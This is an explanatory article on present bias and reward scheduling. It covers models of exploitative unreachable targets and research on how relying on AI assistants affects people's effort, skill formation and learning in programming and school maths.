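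A single distant reward loses value through δ, and a person with a low β puts off the work and may quit. Rewarding every period has a drawback too, because the person then weighs the full effort against a reward reduced by β each time. With one long-term goal, β reduces the later effort as well as the reward, so the person overweights only today's share of the effort.

Akagi and Kurashima computed the best schedules for tasks of 100 periods and found them very sensitive to δ when β is between 0.5 and 0.9 and δ between 0.90 and 0.99, the range they consider realistic. Applying the model to a long task with squared effort gives these intervals between rewards, in periods:

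| | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | One reward at the end |
| β = 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | One reward at the end |
| β = 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | One reward at the end |

As β rises, the best interval between rewards first lengthens and then shortens, and it is longest for people near the threshold for quitting. People with a low β need frequent rewards to keep them from quitting. People with a high β won't quit, and they lose little from the β reduction on each reward, so the designer may as well reward them sooner, before δ reduces the reward's value.

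With δ = 1, splitting a reward helps only if present bias is very strong. In the 2024 model with squared effort, a single reward is best if β is at least 0.5, and a reward every period is best if β is below about 0.41. Between these values, the best interval from one reward to the next changes quickly with β, and is about six periods when β is 0.48.

The interval matters less than the table may suggest, at least if the mistake is to pay too often. With a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.99, paying every period gets 3% less work than the best schedule, while a single reward after 100 periods gets 19% less. Paying every period can lose more, for example 16% if β is 0.7 and δ is 1. If a period is a day, long intervals would be better for people with the Berkeley participants' δ for work.

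These schedules apply only to rewards that the designer controls. An app can't spread the benefit of a healed shoulder evenly over ten weeks, but it can add small rewards along the way. The model also assumes that people see only the current stage's reward, so a patient who knew the whole schedule might behave differently.

### A different curve gives different advice

Akagi, Kim and Kurashima studied the same kind of task in *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (2025), but with continuous time and a hyperbolic discount function. People in this model can still quit midway. If the cost of effort grows with its square, this can happen only if the deadline is more than 2.73/k away, where k is the discount rate. That is about seven months at the average k of 0.013 per day that Kirby and colleagues measured among people who don't use drugs.

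In this model, it is best to split rewards as finely as possible, whatever the person's k. Suppose the task lasts 30 days, the total reward is 100 and k is 0.1 per day. One reward at the end produces about 43 units of work, two produce 46, four produce 49 and daily rewards produce 54. As rewards become more frequent, the amount of work approaches 55 units, which is what someone with no discounting would do.

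In the model with β and δ, every reward counts as later, even one that arrives right after the work. With squared effort and a reward every period, the person still does only √(βδ) times as much as someone without discounting. In the continuous model, a reward that arrives a moment after the effort keeps almost all its value. This difference explains at least part of why the models give different results on splitting, although Akagi and Kurashima say that the precise reason remains unclear.

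Akagi and colleagues suggest modelling time as separate periods for tasks that people plan in chunks, such as exercise that a smartwatch totals each day, and as continuous for tasks that are less clearly divided. The delay before the reward probably matters too. Experiments suggest that present bias fades over hours, so a badge that appears seconds after a session may work more like a reward in the continuous model than a payment at the end of the week would. Akagi and colleagues call the lack of tests on people a significant limitation of their model. Until someone runs those tests, frequent small rewards seem safer, because they are always recommended under one model and often under the other.

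### Rewards that nobody collects

A designer can sometimes get more work out of people by setting a target they will never reach. They work towards it for a while, then give up and get nothing. Akagi and colleagues call this an exploitative reward. Kleinberg and Oren had already raised the possibility of motivating people with rewards they would never claim.

Suppose a task lasts 100 days, effort is squared, the reward is 100 and δ is 1. A person with a β of 0.2 will complete a target of at most 12.2. If the designer sets the target just below 45, the person works for 93 days, does 18.8 units and then quits, so the designer gets 54% more work and pays nothing. The gain shrinks as the bias weakens, to about 5% at a β of 0.5 and to zero above about 0.54.

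A lower δ also weakens the effect, because the distant reward attracts the person less. In the continuous-time hyperbolic model, unreachable targets never produce more work than reachable ones. Exploitation therefore works best on people with strong present bias who otherwise care a lot about the future.

Akagi and Kurashima give three ethical objections. Repeated failure may damage people's confidence in themselves, and it may destroy their trust in whoever sets the targets. The losses also fall mostly on people with the strongest present bias, which creates inequality. This last objection applies even if the scheme increases total output. An app that estimated each user's β could make the problem worse by finding the people who are easiest to exploit.

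A designer can exploit people without intending to. In the two-period example, the designer who mistakenly assumed δ = 1 got 3.3 units of unrewarded work. An employer or an app could limit the damage by paying for partial progress, or by lowering the target when someone falls behind. Health goals are slightly different because a patient who does half his exercises may still benefit from them, though he may also conclude that he is someone who always gives up.

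### Incentives tested on people

The best evidence from real people comes from a method that changes the immediate rewards of each action. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, describe the principle: give points in proportion to how much an action improves the person's long-term prospects, and take points away if it worsens them. A computer works out the long-term value V of every state in a Markov decision process. An action that moves the person from state s to state s′ then earns

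γ · V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a project has five steps, each with an effort cost of 3, and finishing is worth 20. With γ = 1, the project is worth 5 at the start and 8 after one step. The first step earns the difference, 3 points, which cancels its effort cost, while giving up at the start loses 5. Someone who looks only at immediate rewards will therefore carry on. He also can't collect extra points by repeatedly doing and undoing a step, because undoing it loses the points it earned.

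The method's developers first tested it in four experiments. In a flight-planning game with 186 players, the best route required accepting a loss early on. Without help, the median player lost 18.75 points per round, and incentives based on a rule of thumb didn't improve this significantly. With the computed incentives, the median player gained 5 points. In a second experiment with 316 people, the incentives helped when the game showed them already added to the payoffs, but not when players had to do the addition themselves.

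The third experiment was closer to everyday procrastination. People could earn $20 by finishing a to-do list of five daunting writing assignments before a distant deadline. About 85% of those who saw computed points or virtual dollars finished, compared with 56% of the others. Giving every assignment the same number of points made no difference. Most of the benefit came from getting people started. Of those with computed incentives, 87% completed the first assignment, compared with 60% of those without. Almost everyone who completed the first assignment finished the rest.

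In the fourth experiment, one project of five tasks earned a $20 bonus, and another of five equally hard tasks earned only $1. Computed points reduced the share of people who worked on the $1 project from 33% without points to 11%. The share was 42% when the points depended only on each task's length. The computed points did not significantly increase completion of the $20 project.

These results show that well-chosen incentives can improve decisions about delayed rewards. They are weaker evidence for any particular model of short-sightedness, because the method doesn't require knowing a person's β or k. The points may also have helped simply by showing people which tasks mattered most.

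Lieder and colleagues later tested the method outside such short tasks, with a chatbot that encouraged people to drink a glass of water at a chosen time each day. The bot gave more points while the habit was weak, because each repetition strengthened it more at that stage. Over 21 days, people who got points reported drinking their water on 14.7 days on average, compared with 11.6 both in a group that got reminders and written feedback and in a group that got neither.

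The advantage was no longer statistically significant once the points stopped. All three groups still reported drinking water more often than before the experiment, so setting a goal and recording progress may have been enough to maintain the change. With fewer than 30 complete sets of data per group, the study was too small to rule out a lasting benefit from the points. It also didn't compare the computed points with a simpler scheme, such as the same number every day, so it can't show that computing the points was worth the extra effort.

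Research on addiction treatment offers some support for frequent rewards. Lieder and colleagues report that programmes that give patients vouchers for negative drug tests seem to work better when the rewards come promptly and often, and when they are large or grow over time. But people with addictions tend to discount future rewards more steeply than others, so the same schedule may not be best for a physiotherapy patient.

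Sukumar and colleagues have come closer to testing a model of discounting directly. Lieder and colleagues report that Sukumar's team used such a model to compute personal incentives for holding out for a larger, later reward, and tested these incentives with some success in an online game about waiting in a queue. To go further and test Akagi and Kurashima's advice, researchers could measure each person's β and δ for work, then randomly assign people to a single reward or several smaller ones for the same month-long task. If the model is right, people's β and δ should predict which schedule gets the most work from them.

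## How much people lean on AI when effort is costly

An AI can write a student's essay or a programmer's code. Delegating this work saves effort now but may deprive the person of practice that would have improved their skill. Someone who gives too little weight to the future will delegate more than they later wish they had. But a perfectly patient person may delegate just as much if they have decided that the skill isn't worth the effort.

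### More help, less output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker who chooses how much effort to put into a task. In the simplest version, his output depends on the sum of his effort e, his skill s and the help a that he gets from AI, with diminishing returns. Every unit of effort has the same cost. He therefore adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it produces, which happens at some fixed total x*:

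e = x* − s − a, or zero if skill and AI help already exceed x*.

Each extra unit of AI help replaces exactly one unit of the person's effort, so output stays the same until the person stops working altogether. Any further help then raises output.

Workers move up a skill level sooner when they put in more effort, and forgetting moves them down at a constant rate. One of the paper's numerical examples has two skill levels, 0 and 1. A total input of x produces x/(1 + x), and a unit of effort costs 0.3. Unskilled workers become skilled at a rate of 0.01 plus their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a rate of 1. The table compares the results for a worker who ignores the effect of effort on his skill and one who takes it fully into account.

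| AI help | Ignores learning: effort while unskilled | Ignores learning: long-run output | Plans ahead: effort while unskilled | Plans ahead: long-run output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.474 | 1.50 | 0.540 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.492 | 1.21 | 0.590 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.73 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.59 | 0.627 |
| 1.38 | 0 | 0.581 | 0 | 0.581 |

For the worker who ignores learning, raising AI help from 0.35 to 0.83 lowers long-run output from 0.492 to 0.455, less than he would produce with no AI. More help never reduces his output at a given skill level, but he no longer practises, so he spends much more of his time unskilled.

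Aouad and colleagues prove that, with two skill levels, more AI help lowers long-run output over some range if two conditions hold. At the point where unskilled workers stop trying, the percentage loss in learning must be greater than the percentage gain in the skilled worker's lead in output. Skill must also fade fast enough. If either condition fails, more help never lowers long-run output. For example, just before AI help reaches 0.83, another 0.01 of it halves the rate at which unskilled workers become skilled, from 0.02 to 0.01, but increases the skilled worker's lead by less than 1%.

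If skills hardly faded, almost everyone would end up skilled no matter how good the AI was. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem mainly with new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library. In the example, the problem would also disappear if people learned at a rate of 1.6 without trying.

### Planning ahead doesn't prevent the fall

A worker who ignores learning is extremely myopic, since he gives his future skill no weight. Aouad and colleagues support the assumption that workers ignore learning with a global survey of attitudes to AI by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. This evidence is thin, because it is hard to tell from a survey whether people overlook a later harm or have decided to accept it.

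They then extend the model to people who look ahead. In the table, the worker who plans ahead maximises the long-run average of output minus the cost of effort. He works harder while unskilled, because effort also builds his skill. Yet he too puts in less effort as the AI improves, and his long-run output falls by about 7% as the AI goes from 0.95 to 1.38.

This fall isn't a mistake on his part. Output doesn't include the cost of effort. Once he counts that cost, better AI can't make him worse off, because he could always keep his effort the same and produce more.

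Better AI can harm the worker who ignores learning, though it doesn't with the numbers above. If skill faded at a rate of 0.3 instead of 1, raising AI help from 0.7 to 0.83 would lower his average welfare, meaning output minus effort cost, from 0.48 to 0.46. Lower output doesn't show that people are short-sighted. Lower welfare would be better evidence, but researchers would have to measure the cost of effort as well as the work to detect it.

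### An AI that sometimes fails

Relying on AI can lower output even when it doesn't affect a worker's later skill. Suppose a job is worth 1 to a worker, and the effort of doing it himself lowers his payoff by 0.3. An AI can do the whole job but sometimes fails, and he must decide how hard to work before he knows whether it has failed. His payoff is 0.7 if he does the job himself, and on average equals the AI's success rate if he relies on it. In Aouad and colleagues' model, he therefore does the job himself unless the AI succeeds more than 70% of the time. At a success rate of 71%, average output drops from 1 to 0.71, but he is slightly better off.

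He might do better by checking the AI's answer. Suppose, as an invented extension of the example, that the AI succeeds 80% of the time and he can spend effort to find out whether it has. If it has failed, he does the job himself. Relying on the AI without checking is worth 0.8, while checking is worth 0.94 minus the effort it takes, so he should check if that effort is below 0.14. If checking takes 0.2, accepting the occasional wrong answer is a sensible way to save effort. If it takes 0.05, accepting wrong answers is a mistake, unless he overestimates how often the AI is right.

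In Aouad and colleagues' own version, checking costs nothing, but skilled people do it more accurately. They notice when the AI has failed and do the work themselves, which maintains their skill. Unskilled people can't tell, so they may trust the AI every time and never improve. Under some conditions the population splits into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with fewer people in between. Unskilled people may therefore delegate more because they are worse at spotting errors, so a test that finds them delegating more doesn't show that they are less patient.

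### A temptation that nobody gives in to

In these models, an AI that the worker doesn't use can't affect him. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) drops this assumption by giving people a cost of resisting temptation. In its model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project, which is worth 1 now if it succeeds, and a long one, which is worth more if it succeeds but only in the next period. G is the discounted value of success in the long project.

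The researcher is tempted by whatever pays most right now. If the best immediate payoff on offer is τ and he chooses something that pays r now, self-control costs him

α · (τ − r)²,

where α measures how hard he finds it to resist. Because the gap is squared, resisting a temptation twice as large costs four times as much.

Suppose he succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and that G is 1.6 and α is 1. Without AI, the short project has an average payoff of 0.4. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, minus 0.4² = 0.16 for resisting the short one, which leaves 0.48. The table shows what happens when access to AI raises the best immediate payoff to 0.8.

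| What he does | Worth to him without AI | Worth to him with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project alone | 0.48 | 0 |
| Short project with AI | | 0.80 |
| Long project with AI | | 0.64 |

He prefers the long project when AI is unavailable, but switches to the short one when AI is available, even if he does the short one alone. Doing the long project alone now means resisting a payoff of 0.8, which subtracts 0.64 and cancels the long project's whole value.

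He may still have a reason not to use the AI, because in this model only people who work alone become skilled. Once skilled, he always succeeds, and each period is worth 1 to him. With these numbers, he doesn't use the AI if his discount factor δ is above about 0.74. In that case he does the short project alone, although he would have done the long one if the AI had never been available.

This result depends on the shape of the self-control cost. If the cost were linear, a stronger temptation would add the same amount to the cost of both unaided projects, and their order couldn't change. Nobody has to find resisting a large temptation disproportionately hard for AI to change behaviour in other ways, however. Fudenberg and Levine describe four effects:

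- **Blowing off:** he still does the long project but gives it to the AI, so he doesn't learn.
- **Discouragement:** he switches from the long project alone to the short project with AI.
- **Reversal:** he switches from the long project to the short one but does it alone, as in the example.
- **Encouragement:** he becomes skilled, although without AI he would have chosen to stay unskilled.

When AI encourages researchers to acquire skill in this model, it does so by making them worse off if they stay unskilled. A skilled researcher has more tempting short projects to resist, so someone may prefer to stay unskilled and work on long projects without distraction. AI exposes unskilled researchers to the same temptation, which removes this reason for not acquiring the skill.

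The next table gives one example of each effect, with success rates of 0.4 and 0.8 throughout. The last two columns show the average value of a period to him, after discounting.

| Effect | G | α | δ | Value without AI | Value with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Discouragement | 1.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Reversal | 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
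| Encouragement | 5 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the researcher has no self-control problem. He never becomes skilled, but he is better off with the AI than without it. A supervisor who saw only his stalled progress might think he had given in to temptation. In the row for reversal, he becomes skilled either way, and his loss comes entirely from the first period. He loses most under encouragement, though he ends up with a skill he would otherwise lack.

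Fudenberg and Levine say that their model produces effects that don't arise under present bias. This is convincing for reversal, because a low β reduces the value of later rewards by the same proportion whether or not an unused AI is available today, so it can't by itself change how someone ranks the two unaided projects. The claim would be too strong for blowing off, which needs neither present bias nor temptation. A present-biased person could also switch to short projects with AI because their rewards are immediate. Expecting to use AI later can also affect what he starts today, much as Kleinberg and Oren's students enrol because of a course option they never take.

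The model also assumes that a skilled person never does better with AI than alone. Fudenberg and Levine accept that AI can strengthen the incentive to learn if experts benefit most from using it. If AI outperforms even experts, someone who never learns to do the task alone may not lose much, as long as they can keep using the AI.

### Reliance that feeds on itself

People may also come to rely on AI without weighing up effort or the future. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who simply does more of whatever has been working. His skill s and the AI's skill a both lie between 0 and 1, and he delegates a share p of his tasks. His skill rises when

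(1 − p)(1 − s) > D · p · s,

where the left side is learning from practice, the right side is forgetting, and D is how fast unused skill fades. He delegates more when

(1 − s)² > (1 − a)² + c,

which means that his own average error is larger than the AI's. The last term, c, is any extra cost that he attaches to delegating. It is zero in the main model.

Because a person adjusts the share of work he delegates to AI, in the long run he either does everything himself and becomes fully skilled, or delegates everything and loses his skill. The outcome depends on which side of a boundary he starts. If the share he delegates never changed, his skill would settle at the same level wherever it started.

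Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and D is 2. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 40% of his tasks will end up delegating all of them. If he attaches a cost of 0.11 to delegating, he treats the AI as though its skill were 0.4, the same as his own. The boundary at his skill level then lies at 43%, above his starting share, so he ends up fully skilled instead. Such a cost could come from self-control, training that rewards practice, or extra steps in the software.

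The cost of effort matters most early on, when a beginner performs much worse than the AI and has strong reason to delegate. Better AI makes it more likely that people keep delegating instead of learning, because more of them start out below its level. The problem can also go unnoticed for longer, since even a learner who practises may take a long time to overtake the AI.

The harm from the low-skill outcome depends on how good the AI is and whether people can keep using it. If the AI's skill is 0.95, its average error is only 0.0025, so someone who delegates everything performs almost perfectly until they have to work alone. When Huang and Vishnoi assume that people learn by studying the AI's answers, they still find a low-skill outcome, but skill no longer falls to zero.

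In this model, even a person with no present bias can lose a skill he would have wanted to keep, because he judges each way of working by its recent results. An app that tried to make him more patient would therefore not address the cause. Showing him his scores on occasional tasks done without AI might help more.

### Programmers and pupils

Randomised experiments confirm that AI help can reduce learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Most were junior, and they had used Python every week for at least a year. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, they completed two coding tasks with the library, Trio, and then took a quiz on it.

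Participants with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster on average. Their scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* notes that participants who delegated everything did gain some productivity.

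The researchers assigned AI access at random, but participants chose how to use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise with AI, therefore treats the contrast between styles of use as descriptive. People who asked conceptual questions may already have been more interested in the library or better at programming.

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with about 1,000 high-school pupils practising maths. One group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

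| Group | Practice score compared with the control group | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* gives the figures for GPT Base, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds those for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, despite large gains in practice scores. Judged by practice scores alone, both assistants would have looked successful.

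Bastani and colleagues describe pupils as using GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils may have wanted to avoid effort, but steady impatience is unlikely to explain much of this. At the average discount rate that Kirby and colleagues measured (k = 0.013 per day), a pupil would still give an exam two weeks away 85% of its full weight. Strong present bias could explain the behaviour. So could a mistaken belief, since a pupil who follows a clear solution may think he has learned the method and so not realise he is giving up anything later.

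To support treating AI as a temptation, Fudenberg and Levine also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) on "cognitive surrender", which is when people delegate their reasoning to AI even though this harms their understanding or performance. But people who accept a wrong answer may simply believe it, in which case they have no temptation to resist.

### Separating short-sightedness from saving effort

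The experiments on programmers and pupils show how AI affected learning, but not whether people would still have relied on it as much if they had understood and fully weighed the consequences. A developer who never expects to use Trio again, for example, loses little by letting the AI write the code. The success of GPT Tutor doesn't answer this question either, because its hints would protect learning whether pupils were impatient, mistaken or uninterested in maths.

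Researchers could vary how much the skill will matter later, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that they will have to use the library without AI next month. People who ignore learning, like the myopic worker in Aouad and colleagues' model, would delegate just as much whether or not they were told, while people who plan ahead would practise more if told. If the participants who were told did practise more, that would rule out complete neglect of the future, but not a mild present bias.

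If people caught more errors when an AI's wrong answers were easier to check, that would suggest that the effort of checking had deterred them before. It wouldn't show that they had been short-sighted, since the benefit of checking an answer comes almost at once.

Researchers could detect a change of mind by borrowing the method of the Berkeley work experiment. Pupils would choose how many problems should come with full answers instead of hints, once in advance and again on the day. If they asked for more full answers on average on the day, that would point to present bias. A pupil who asked for full answers both times might instead care less about maths.

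The effort of resisting temptation could produce the same change of mind. To distinguish it from present bias, researchers could ask people to choose between a short and a long project, both to be done without AI, and vary whether the list also includes a tempting AI option. If adding that option changed which unaided project people preferred, present bias (a low β) couldn't easily explain it.

Designers can act before these tests are done. Aouad and colleagues suggest small obstacles before an AI gives its answer, such as a clarifying question, and Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access. If these measures applied to everyone, they would also burden people who have good reasons to delegate. An assistant could instead ask learners in advance which tasks they want to be able to do alone, then give only hints on those and do the rest.
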